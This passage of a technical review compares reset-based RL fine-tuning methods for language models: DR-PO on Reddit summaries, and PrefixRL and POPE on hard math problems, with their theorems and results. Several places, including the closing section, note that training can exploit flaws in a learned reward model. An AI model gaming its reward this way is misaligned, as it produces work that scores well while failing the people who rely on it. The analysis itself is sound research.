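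Liu and colleagues warn about this mismatch. They report that giving hints of random length throughout training often makes performance collapse when the model has to work without them, so they gradually shorten the hints to zero. DR-PO's performance did not collapse, since its summaries beat PPO's when GPT-4 was the judge. The starting model had already learned to write summaries, so writing a reasonable opening was probably not the hard part. The mismatch could matter more for a proof, where the first step may determine whether the whole attempt succeeds. Mixing in attempts that start from the prompt, as PPO++ does, is a simple safeguard.

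### What the theorem guarantees

Chang and colleagues prove a bound on how far DR-PO's final policy $\hat\pi$ can fall short of a target policy $\pi^\star$. The target can be any good policy and doesn't have to be the best one. The bound depends on how well the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers the target's whole responses, measured by the same kind of ratio as in Zhan and colleagues' analysis:

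$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $J$ for average true reward, the theorem says that with high probability

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \underbrace{\big(\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}}_{\text{reward-model error}} \;+\; \underbrace{2H\sqrt{C}\;\varepsilon_{\text{value}}}_{\text{value-estimation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2H^{3/2}\, r_{\max} \log C}{\sqrt{T}} + \lambda H \log C}_{\text{optimization error}}$$

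where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a response, $T$ is the number of rounds and $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient.

**Reward-model error.** The reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between the starting model's responses, and $\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}$ is its typical error on such responses. This error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, and the constant $\kappa$ accounts for its being larger when lopsided comparisons are possible. But the errors that matter are on other responses. The reward model may undervalue the target's responses, and the factor $\sqrt{C}$ limits how much worse its errors can be there. It may also overvalue responses that the trained policy drifts toward, and there the factor is $\sqrt{C_{\text{near}}}$, where $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest coverage ratio of any policy that the KL penalty lets training reach.

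**Value-estimation error.** To improve the policy, DR-PO must estimate how much reward will follow if the policy writes a particular token in a particular state. It learns this from the tries that start at dataset states, and $\varepsilon_{\text{value}}$ is the typical error in those states. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of stored responses used in each round. The estimates matter most in the states that the target policy would visit, so $\sqrt{C}$ appears again. The factor $H$ accounts for errors that can add up over the length of the response.

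The first part of the optimization error comes from the limited number of rounds and vanishes as $T$ grows. The second comes from the KL penalty and remains however long training lasts.

With suitable settings, and ignoring the effect of $\varepsilon$ on $C_{\text{near}}$, reaching a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ requires a number of comparisons that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The number of stored responses needed per round grows at the same rate. The proof uses fresh responses in each round, and the number of rounds also grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the total number of stored responses has to grow like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

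### What the theorem assumes

The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model or another known function that links reward differences to choices. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward function, and the value estimator must be able to represent the exact values of every policy that arises during training. Both must fit their data as well as possible, and each policy update must be exact in every state. The starting model must give some probability to everything the target policy writes, and both the comparisons and the stored responses must be independent samples from the starting model.

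The algorithm in the proof also differs from the one in the experiments. It updates the policy with the natural policy gradient, which PPO only approximates. Right after each cut, it draws the next token from the starting model half the time, so training keeps testing tokens that the current policy no longer picks. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from all the rounds, not specifically to the last one, which people would normally use.

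Even if every assumption held, the bound would be too loose to predict a real training run. In the ten-choice example with a random starting model, $C$ is 1,024. For a shortfall of at most 0.1, the paper's settings require about 170 million rounds, though random guessing solves the problem after about a thousand tries. The theorem is more useful for identifying the sources of error and what each depends on.

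### Resets use coverage but don't create it

The theorem compares DR-PO only with policies that the data covers. If the starting model imitates the target policy reasonably well, $C$ is small and the guarantee is strong. If the starting model writes the target's responses only once in a million samples, $C$ is a million, and the number of comparisons and stored responses has to grow in proportion. If it never writes them, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The update in the proof can't give any probability to a token that has zero probability under the starting model.

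This also means the theorem doesn't explain the ten-choice example. That example has a random policy and a dataset that contains the right sequence. In the theorem, the dataset comes from the starting model, so if that model is random, only one stored response in 1,024 is right. Cutting a random response at a random point and continuing at random succeeds once in 1,024 tries, the same rate as starting from the prompt.

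Coverage enters the proof in separate places, and a better dataset would reduce only the value-estimation error, because only that term depends on where generation starts. If the dataset contained the right sequence in the ten-choice example, the same proof steps would give a coverage factor of at most 4 under that term's square root, instead of about 2,000. The other terms would stay the same, because the reward model would still learn from comparisons between the starting model's responses and the penalty would still pull toward the starting model. The summarization experiments, which use human-written summaries, are closer to this case than to the theorem as stated.

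A stored response doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose it gets the first eight choices right and the last two wrong. If the cut falls after the eighth choice, a random policy finds the correct ending a quarter of the time. Averaged over all ten cuts, about 5% of tries succeed, which is fifty times the rate when starting from the prompt. The policy would then learn a response that the dataset doesn't contain, much as the Atari agent beat its demonstration.

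But if the stored response goes wrong at the third choice, no try that starts after that point can succeed. Only 0.07% of tries then succeed, compared with 0.1% when starting from the prompt. Resets can therefore improve on the dataset when its responses are close to better ones, but they waste tries when its responses go wrong early.

### The penalty pulls both ways

The KL coefficient $\lambda$ appears in two terms of the bound, with opposite effects. The term $\lambda H \log C$ is the reward the policy may give up by staying near the starting model, and it shrinks with $\lambda$. In the ten-choice example, it is 0.69 at $\lambda = 0.01$, which leaves hardly any guarantee when the maximum reward is 1. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it falls to 0.07.

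A smaller $\lambda$ also lets the policy drift further from the responses on which the reward model learned. Chang and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the starting model, in any state during the $T$ rounds, by

$$\frac{T\, r_{\max}}{\lambda}$$

and $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest coverage ratio over all policies within that distance. Dividing $\lambda$ by ten multiplies the permitted distance by ten. More rounds have the same effect, so training for longer reduces the optimization error but makes reward-model errors potentially more costly.

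With the settings the paper recommends, this limit has no practical effect. In the ten-choice example with a target shortfall of 0.1, the permitted divergence is about 360 billion, but a policy with two options can diverge from a coin flip by at most 0.69. $C_{\text{near}}$ is then one divided by the probability of the starting model's rarest response. For 40-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C_{\text{near}}$ is at least $10^{188}$, and the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows in proportion to it.

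The paper's appendix replaces these ratios with a weaker condition, based on the largest possible ratio between a candidate reward function's error on the policy's responses and its error on the starting model's. This number may be modest for a large reward model, but nobody knows how to calculate it. In practice, people set $\lambda$ by trial and error. The DR-PO summarization experiments used 0.05, the same value as for PPO.

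Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic method guards against the same danger but is hard to compute. DR-PO needs only ordinary model fitting, but its only protection is the KL penalty. Because it collects no new labels, it has no way to correct the score if resets lead it to a flaw in the reward model.

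## How well did dataset reset work on summaries and dialogue?

The 2024 DR-PO experiments are still the main evidence on dataset reset with a reward learned from human preferences. On Reddit summaries, DR-PO clearly beat PPO while staying about as close to the starting model as PPO did, but it is much less clear that better exploration was the reason.

### Reddit summaries

Chang and colleagues used 2.8-billion-parameter models from Pythia, an open family of language models. They first trained the starting model to imitate the human summaries for one pass through the data. They trained the reward model on human comparisons, and it matched human choices on 66% of held-out pairs. They then ran PPO and DR-PO on the same posts, but only DR-PO reused the human summaries, starting every attempt partway through one.

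The team trained each method three times. GPT-4 then chose between the model's summary and the human one for 600 test posts, based on accuracy, coverage and coherence.

| Training | Wins against human summaries | Reward-model score | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.33 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.32 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.84 |

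DR-PO beats PPO by 7.9 points, a large lead compared with the spread between runs (2.5 points for PPO and 1.7 for DR-PO). The two policies are also at similar KL distances from the starting model, which matters because a policy can often score higher just by drifting further from it. With the KL coefficient of 0.05 used in training, the score minus the penalty is 0.68 for DR-PO and 0.35 for PPO.

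The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate of how often DR-PO would beat PPO, which these win rates don't measure directly. The reward-model scores differ by 0.35, and the log-odds of the two win rates differ by almost exactly the same amount. Either gap implies that a DR-PO summary would win about 59% of the time. The training reward didn't use GPT-4, so GPT-4's judgments make it less likely that DR-PO scored higher only by exploiting flaws in the reward model.

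Chang and colleagues also varied the share of attempts that started from a human summary, with one run per setting.

| Share of attempts with a reset | Wins against human summaries | Reward-model score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.08 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.77 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.63 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.32 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.65 |

They point out that every share of resets beat PPO. But with 600 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points before counting any difference between runs, so the one-point lead at 25% is weak evidence. The lead at 100% is more convincing because it matches the result from three runs.

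### News articles and dialogue

Chang and colleagues tested whether policies trained on human summaries of Reddit posts could also summarize news. They gave the policies articles from CNN and the Daily Mail without further training. DR-PO's summaries beat human-written ones 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO, 6.0% for DPO and 10.5% for a model fine-tuned on news summaries.

Resets didn't seem to harm transfer, but all four models lost to the human summaries at least 88% of the time. DR-PO's lead over the news model was also small. If GPT-4 judged 600 articles, the same number as for Reddit, DR-PO beat the human summaries 72 times and the news model did so 63 times, a difference that could easily be chance.

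The dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people compared replies from an AI assistant. Chang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, again with three runs and GPT-4 as the judge. They report that DR-PO beat PPO, DPO and the starting model, and that PPO and DR-PO improved more than DPO and the starting model when model size increased to 6.9 billion parameters. They plot these win rates but don't give the numbers. The result is useful mainly as a sign that DR-PO's advantage isn't limited to one task or one small model.

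### Better exploration, or more use of human text?

These experiments, unlike the theorem, restarted from human-written text. DR-PO might therefore have performed better because resets took it to useful states that PPO rarely visited, or because it benefited more from good human writing, which PPO did not use during reinforcement learning.

Some of the results suggest that DR-PO didn't mainly learn to copy the human summaries. If it had, its summaries should share more words with them than PPO's do, but ROUGE-1, a standard measure of single-word overlap, was 33.7 for both methods on Reddit. The human summaries also weren't new to either policy, since the starting model had already been trained on them.

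Other results make it hard to believe that resets led to excellent summaries that PPO could never have found. GPT-4 already preferred PPO's summaries to the human ones 62.3% of the time. The human summaries were better than the starting model's, but they weren't far beyond what PPO could find, unlike the rewarded sequence in the ten-choice example. Resets could still have helped, because the opening of an ordinary summary can lead to a very good one.

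The effect of the reset share doesn't fit the ten-choice example well either. In that example, resetting a quarter of the attempts raises a random policy's success rate from 0.1% to about 2.6%, and resetting all of them raises it to 10%. Resetting the first quarter makes learning possible, and resetting the rest only speeds it up. In the summarization runs, the reward score rose at 25%, but it rose more between 75% and 100%. Each setting was run only once, so this is weak evidence against the example.

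DR-PO's sample summaries don't look hard for a model to find. One Reddit user asked for advice about a friend's boss, a school principal, and DR-PO's summary repeats the post's title almost word for word, including "threatening to fire anyone who questions his leadership". Another summary mostly tidies the grammar of its post's title and adds a few words. A starting model would probably not need resets to learn to reuse the title, though two samples are too few to tell what DR-PO usually wrote.

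Resets might also have helped by making credit easier to assign, since the policy generates only the end of each summary. That could speed up learning even if PPO starting from the prompt alone would eventually have produced equally good summaries.

The closest thing to a control is PPO++, an earlier method from Chang and colleagues that took its prefixes from the starting model. Its summaries were only slightly better than PPO's. In those experiments, both methods had an extra training term that rewarded them for giving the human text a high probability, so they had equal access to human text and differed only in that PPO++ used resets on 60% of attempts.

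PPO++ did not clearly outperform PPO on two other tasks with automatic rewards, with three runs each. On writing positive film reviews, both methods got a sentiment score of 0.97. On writing a sentence that contains given words, they scored 16.94 and 16.91 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human-written sentences.

These small gains fit the idea that human prefixes were important to DR-PO's success. However, the PPO++ summarization runs also used a different language model, a different judge, and a KL coefficient of 0.002 instead of 0.05.

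A proper test would add two kinds of run to the DR-PO experiment and leave everything else alone:

- **PPO with a supervised term on the human summaries.** If this matched DR-PO, the policy would have needed only more practice with human text, and not resets.
- **DR-PO with prefixes from the starting model.** If this matched the original, human prefixes would be unnecessary, and the experiment would also be closer to the theorem.

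If both fell short, the most likely explanation would be that human summaries are especially useful starting points. Even then, the runs wouldn't show whether the benefit came from exploration or from easier credit assignment.

Measuring exploration directly would require drawing many summaries per post from the starting model and the PPO policy, then checking how often either produces one that people like as much as DR-PO's. Chang and colleagues report average scores and KL distances, which don't show how often this happens. A KL of 16 means a policy writes its typical summary about nine million times as often as the starting model did, but PPO reached that distance without resets. A summary can also be rare only because of its exact wording, even if the starting model often writes others that are just as good.

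### How strong was the PPO baseline?

The size of DR-PO's lead depends on how well PPO was set up. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced OpenAI's summarization project with Pythia models, training PPO on a million attempts, or about 8.6 passes through the posts. Chang and colleagues list one pass for their PPO runs, and two for the experiment on reset shares. PPO may still have been improving when those runs ended, so DR-PO may have learned faster without being able to reach a better final result.

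Sampling temperature could matter even more. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Each probability is raised to the power of one divided by the temperature, and the results are rescaled so that they sum to one. If two possible next tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, these become 64% and 36% at a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used for PPO, and 98% and 2% at 0.1.

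Chang and colleagues report in their appendix that they used a temperature of 0.1 for "all processes". If that includes generation during training, PPO explored with very little randomness, and the human prefixes would have been DR-PO's main source of variety. Resets might then help much less when PPO samples at an ordinary temperature, and raising the temperature would be a simpler fix. This concern does not apply if the setting was used only for the final evaluation.

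*REBEL* (2024), which shares some authors with the DR-PO paper, gives some idea of how much baseline results can vary. Its experiments used the same posts, model size and number of runs, and GPT-4 again compared 600 summaries with human ones. GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries 67.4% of the time, about five points more than in the DR-PO paper. The REBEL method, which adjusts the policy's log-probabilities to match differences in reward and doesn't use dataset resets, had a win rate of 70.2%, the same as DR-PO's.

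This shows that methods that always start from the prompt could produce better summaries. It doesn't make resets redundant, because DR-PO reached the same win rate at a KL distance of 16.84 from its starting model, while REBEL and its PPO baseline had drifted much further, to 29.0 and 27.2. The two papers also used different starting models.

### What GPT-4 was rewarding

No people judged the final summaries in the DR-PO experiments, and GPT-4 may have preferred some for being longer. In one published example, about a 22-year-old who has fallen for a friend while living with a girlfriend, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summary because it was more detailed and called the human one "too abbreviated". Huang and colleagues use the same post as an example, and their reward model also favored the longer summary, scoring PPO's at 2.9 and the terse human one at −1.7.

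More detail can be a real improvement, but it can also be a side effect of length. Huang and colleagues found that a change to PPO that shortened summaries also lowered their win rate. Chang and colleagues don't report the length of their summaries, so readers can't tell how much of DR-PO's lead would remain among summaries of equal length. Having people compare summaries of equal length would be more informative than another set of GPT-4 win rates.

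### Replications and later work

We found no independent replication of DR-PO's results on preferences. The public code, Cornell-RL's *Dateset Reset Policy Optimization* (2024), is a modified copy of Huang and colleagues' code, and its owners have not updated it since the day they posted it.

The closest follow-up that uses preference rewards is *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), which applies resets to conversations with several turns. Its method, REFUEL, resets to the beginning of a turn instead of partway through a response. It takes these starting points from the policy's own conversations, so it doesn't test whether a dataset is a good source of them.

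The later studies that we found on the Reddit task change the reward model, not the starting point. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), PPO's win rate against human summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7% when the researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. A separate, stronger reward model judged the summaries, so the gain isn't directly comparable with DR-PO's. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), which uses Pythia 2.8B, also updates the reward model during training and attributes its improvement entirely to the better reward model.

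These results suggest that inaccurate scores at least partly limited PPO's summaries, but we found no experiment that combines resets with an updated reward model. Work on resets has largely moved to reasoning problems, as in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which cites DR-PO.

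## Do resets help on problems the model almost never solves?

The clearest tests of this question use math problems with checkable rewards, so reward-model error can't affect the results. The results are therefore evidence about exploration, and only indirectly about human preferences.

Ordinary training provides almost no learning signal on problems that the policy rarely solves, because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group is wrong. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all the answers in a group of eight will be wrong 99.2% of the time. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved fewer than half of the problems in a widely used training set when given 32 attempts at each.

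Two other changes were meant to increase exploration. One added a bonus for unpredictable next tokens, and the other, tested in separate runs, loosened PPO-style clipping so that rare successes could have more influence. Neither made noticeably more hard problems solvable, and both made the policy's token choices increasingly random. Training directly on pass@k did worse as $k$ increased, because that objective still provides no learning signal without a correct answer.

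### Recycling a rare success

PrefixRL, which Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Reuse your FLOPs*, applies the idea behind DR-PO to these problems. The main experiment used 1,000 hard math problems and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which the team had first fine-tuned to write long reasoning. The model had failed every problem in all 512 attempts. The method works as follows:

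1. For each problem, keep sampling from the starting model until one answer is correct, and store that solution.
2. Cut the solution at three random points, each between 40% and 80% of the way through. This gives three prefixes.
3. Let the current policy continue from each prefix, and check its final answer.
4. Update the policy on the tokens it wrote, but not on the borrowed prefix.
5. Include the original problems in the training data as well, one for every three prefixed ones.

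A prefix helps most when it contains the key idea. In the examples that Setlur and colleagues plot, the model's success rate stays near zero as the prefix gets longer, then jumps once the prefix reaches a decisive step, such as naming the right lemma.

The strongest baseline was to fine-tune on the stored solutions and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the original training problems with half the computation, even counting the computation used to collect the solutions. Its final accuracy on these problems was more than 45 points higher with Llama and 30 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

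Results on new problems are more informative than accuracy on training problems, which can include memorized answers, although the baseline could have memorized them too. On AIME 2025, PrefixRL's pass@1 was 12 points above the fine-tuning baseline with equal computation. Its lead over the baselines widened with more attempts, reaching 28 points at pass@64, which is the opposite of sharpening. Fine-tuning on the stored solutions made the policy's token choices much more predictable before reinforcement learning began, and pass@64 fell after about 100 updates.

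Storing a success helps so much because ordinary training rarely finds one on these problems and would normally use it in only one update. With 400 updates, 128 problems per update and eight attempts per problem, ordinary training would make roughly 410 attempts at each of the 1,000 problems. If the success rate stayed at one in 1,000, there would be a 66% chance of never seeing a correct answer to a given problem. PrefixRL needs about 1,000 attempts to collect a solution, but can then use it throughout training. Collection only requires sampling, which takes about a quarter as much computation per token as sampling and training together. Prefixed attempts are also shorter, which saves computation and makes the gradient less noisy.

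The prefixes don't have to come from the model being trained. Llama learned about as well from prefixes written by Qwen as from its own, both on the training problems and on AIME 2025. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less, and Llama needed more attempts to produce each correct solution. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's solutions are less likely to contain intermediate steps that a stronger model can use.

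### What the theorems guarantee

Setlur and colleagues prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change the goal of training, under two assumptions. Every stored solution must be correct, and some policy that the model could represent must write all of them with certainty. PrefixRL maximizes

$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) = \sum_{(x,z)} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{correct} \mid x, z) \;+\; \sum_{x} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{correct} \mid x)$$

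where $x$ is a problem and $z$ is a prefix of its stored solution. With 3,000 prefixed problems and 1,000 original ones, this total can't exceed 4,000. A policy that writes the stored solutions word for word reaches 4,000, since it also completes every prefix correctly. Any policy that maximizes the total must therefore reach 4,000 too, which means solving all 1,000 original problems.

The argument depends on including the original problems, because without the second sum, a policy could complete every prefix and still fail whenever it had to write the opening itself. The theorem also concerns only the best possible policy and doesn't show that training will find it.

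A further theorem bounds how far the policy falls short after $T$ updates, each based on $N$ completions. Constants aside, the bound is

$$J^\star - J(\bar\pi_T) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J$ is the average success rate on the original problems, $\bar\pi_T$ is the average of the policies from all $T$ rounds, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\mu$ is the policy that writes the stored solutions. $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Setlur and colleagues point out that if the starting model finds each solution within $R$ attempts, the KL term is only about $\log R$, or 6.9 for 1,000 attempts. DR-PO's bound instead grows with the square root of the coverage ratio.

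This comparison is too favorable to PrefixRL. The $\log R$ figure applies to a policy that produces the full range of the starting model's correct solutions, but the theorem assumes that $\mu$ always writes one particular solution. If that solution has 10,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8 under the starting model, the KL divergence is about 2,200.

The proof also leaves out a factor equal to the length of the response. In the ten-choice example, a random policy falls short of the perfect one by 0.999, which is the sum of the gains from correcting each choice in turn. The proof uses their average, 0.0999, instead. Restoring the factor weakens the bound, but the bound still doesn't grow exponentially with length.

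That is enough to show that, in the worst case, ordinary training can need far more attempts than PrefixRL. The problem is a longer version of the ten-choice example, with $H$ choices. Over $TN$ attempts from the prompt, the chance of ever seeing a reward is at most $TN/2^H$. With 40 choices and a million attempts, that is about one in a million. PrefixRL can learn the last choices first, so the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with $H$.

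But in this example PrefixRL receives the correct sequence as its dataset. If it had to collect that sequence by sampling from the random starting model, it would need about a trillion attempts for 40 choices, as ordinary training does. The separation therefore shows how much a known solution helps, but not that a model can find its own solutions in few attempts.

### Why practice at finishing improves the start

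The theorems don't explain PrefixRL's most surprising result, which Setlur and colleagues call *back-generalization*. When they trained some policies only on prefixed problems, accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those used in training, then for shorter ones, and finally for the original problems with no prefix. When the training prefixes were all very long, the improvement took more training to reach the original problems, but it was measurable after 800 updates. With prefixes from another model family, training only on long prefixes still had little effect at that point.

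Part of the explanation could be what researchers call stitching. The policy learns to finish from certain states, so it succeeds more often when it reaches one of them unaided. Stitching would help even if the policy kept starting its solutions the same way. Setlur and colleagues found that the way it started them did change, although training never updated the policy on those first steps directly. A language model uses the same parameters at every state, so learning how to finish can alter how it begins.

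One experiment trained a policy on a single problem and counted mentions of particular theorems to check whether the policy was simply copying the prefixes. More than half of the prefixed versions of the problem referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first about 90% of the policy's continuations did too. These mentions declined steadily during training, while Dirichlet's theorem, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, became more common. The same shift appeared when the policy answered the problem without a prefix. The policy had moved away from the strategy it was given, so imitation can't explain the result.

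Another experiment placed a solved problem in the context before the problem to be solved. The solved problem was about friendships among 300 people and the other was about schedules in a sports league, but both concern how many links each member of a network has. After training on the league problem with the solved friendship problem in the context, the policy solved the league problem within four attempts 63% of the time, and the friendship problem 60% of the time with nothing else in the context. Ordinary training on the league problem alone reached 18% on that problem and transferred little to the friendship problem. An unrelated geometry problem in the context gave no such benefit.

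This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only three problems. The checker looked only at the final number, and the solved example contained that number for the friendship problem, so recall could account for some of the 60%. The probability of the example's exact text barely rose, which rules out word-for-word copying but not recall of the answer. Testing on new problems of the same kind would settle this.

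Qu and colleagues tested the mechanism in a different way. Reasoning models often revisit earlier steps, so a policy that starts from a borrowed partial solution may rework parts of it and so pass through states it could plausibly reach without help. When they told the policy not to repeat or refer to the borrowed steps, it did better with the partial solution and worse without it. This supports their explanation, because the instruction made the practice easier but removed the part that overlapped with solving the problem from scratch.

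### When the improvement doesn't carry over

Back-generalization has been observed but isn't guaranteed. In *When All Rollouts Fail*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that a policy may come to depend on the opening it was given and be unable to reproduce the full reasoning alone. In their alternative, the policy writes the entire solution, while a second model that has seen the answer limits each next token to those both models consider likely. When all of the policy's own attempts had failed, this method produced a correct solution in up to 80% of cases.

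*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta et al., 2026) makes the related criticism that guided training maximizes success with help, whereas users need success without it. In its experiments, guided methods did worse than plain GRPO on models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The paper proposes weighting each guided answer by the policy's probability of writing it without the guidance, divided by its probability of writing it with the guidance. If the policy solves a problem 0.1% of the time alone and 50% of the time with help, successful answers get an average weight of 0.002.

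In its exact form, the correction removes the mismatch and makes the average update the same as in ordinary training. On a problem with a 0.1% success rate, that update is tiny, which is why the mismatch was useful. Agrawal and colleagues' working version, which adds clipping and other approximations, beat GRPO by an average of 3.9 points across math benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the theory gives little reason to expect it to help on the hardest problems.

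Other experiments suggest that small models can benefit from prefixes. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) compared methods at equal training computation on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. On new hard math problems, GRPO scored 30.1% and a version of PrefixRL scored 36.2%, averaged over three runs each. Beliaev's own method, which shortens the prefixes as the policy improves and removes them by the end, scored 48.2%. Its advantage over GRPO shrank with model size, from 22 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 9 points at 4 billion. The disagreement with Agrawal and colleagues may come from the choice of model or from how each study selected and withdrew its prefixes, but neither study isolates the cause.

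### POPE: a partial solution from an expert

PrefixRL needs a correct solution to the problem before it can start. POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) uses solutions from people or another trusted source, which Qu and colleagues call an oracle. For each hard problem, they test prefixes of several lengths and keep the shortest one from which the starting model finds a correct answer. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training uses equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of each problem.

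POPE puts the partial solution in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from there. This isn't strictly a state reset, because the policy doesn't have to treat the text as something it has already written. Human solutions are usually much terser than a reasoning model's own work, and the instruction lets the policy expand on them. POPE therefore relies on the model being good at following instructions.

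Qu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Some runs added easy problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time. They tested the policies on the hard problems, AIME 2025, and HMMT 2025, which is harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
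| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard + 256 easy, with guidance | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy, with guidance | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When training included only hard problems, ordinary training raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%, so the model could learn to solve some of them without guidance. Guidance added about two more points to pass@1 and almost ten to pass@16, which means it mostly increased the number of problems the model solved at least occasionally. Guidance had a much larger effect on pass@1 when training also included 1,000 easy problems, raising it from 2.2% to 14.0%.

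The same human solutions can be useful starting points even when imitating them works poorly. A policy fine-tuned on the full solutions solved 2.0% of the hard problems at pass@1 and scored 33.9% on AIME, well below the starting model's AIME score. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write solutions and how the model reasons.

### Why easy problems can hold back hard ones

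The drop from 13.6% to 2.2% goes beyond the uneven progress of ordinary training, because the easy problems seem to have made the hard ones harder to learn. Qu and colleagues attribute it to *ray interference*, an effect named in earlier reinforcement-learning research. Problems that already earn rewards dominate the updates, and because the policy uses the same parameters for all problems, those updates can make it worse at the hard ones.

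Another, simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the policy may have visited each hard problem less often when easy ones were mixed in, which alone would slow learning. The listed settings are 1,000 updates with 32 problems each. If every run used them, the policy would have visited each hard problem about 125 times when training on hard problems alone, but only about 25 times with 1,000 easy problems mixed in.

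Qu and colleagues tested this in a smaller experiment with just one easy and one hard problem, where they also compared progress by the number of attempts at the hard one. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly when an unrelated easy one was added. So interference does seem to occur, at least for this pair, although the drop in the larger experiment probably overstates its size.

The guided run with 1,000 easy problems solved about six times as many hard problems at pass@1 as the unguided run, even though it had more problems to get through. The number of visits to each problem therefore can't explain the benefit of guidance. Guided attempts earn rewards early, so the hard problems can influence the updates before the easy ones dominate them.

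### The model's own solutions or someone else's?

PrefixRL needs computation and a reliable checker, but no expert. It works best on problems that the model solves rarely, but often enough to collect solutions by repeated attempts. Collecting solutions to 1,000 problems takes about a million attempts if the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and about a billion if it succeeds once in a million. If the model never succeeds, there are no solutions to store. A stronger model can supply the solutions instead, as Qwen did for Llama.

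POPE avoids that search by relying on expert solutions. These can supply an idea that the model would almost never produce, so POPE is the better choice when coverage is extremely poor. However, the model must understand the idea well enough to complete the solution from there. Qu and colleagues expect guidance to be insufficient when the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and suggest that the model may then have to train on the solution directly.

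The two papers don't compare their methods with each other. With the adaptive method, Beliaev scored 48.2% using the dataset's reference solutions and 46.2% using solutions sampled from a model, a difference within the margin of error. The reference solutions came from another reasoning model, not people, so the result is weak evidence about human-written solutions.

Short strategy hints may help more than part of a correct solution. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), policies trained with a variety of these hints averaged 43.8% on two years of AIME problems. Policies trained with prefixes of correct solutions averaged 41.5%, even with the best prefix length chosen separately for each year. The hints only had to suggest plausible directions that the policy would otherwise have missed, and didn't have to contain correct reasoning.

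### When no program can check the prefix

If a solution reaches the correct final answer, every prefix of it has at least one continuation that succeeds. A preference label doesn't show that a prefix can lead to a good response. If a labeler prefers a bland summary of the first-date post to a garbled one, the bland summary's opening may still lead only to mediocre summaries.

Suppose the best summary has a reward of 10, but nothing that begins with the stored opening can score above 7. Practice from that opening teaches the policy to reach 7. The consistency proof no longer applies because it assumes the stored responses are the best possible. A policy with separate parameters for every state could still learn the best response to the prompt, but it would show no back-generalization. A language model uses the same parameters for every state, so behavior learned from mediocre openings could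 carry over to the responses it writes from scratch.

Step 1 of PrefixRL also has no safe equivalent. A reward model's score doesn't show whether a summary is correct, so the natural substitute is to draw many samples and keep the highest-scoring one. But a large enough search will probably find a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model. PrefixRL would then store that response and repeatedly start from its opening. Human-written prefixes, as in DR-PO, avoid this search, but the reward model still has to score the continuations.

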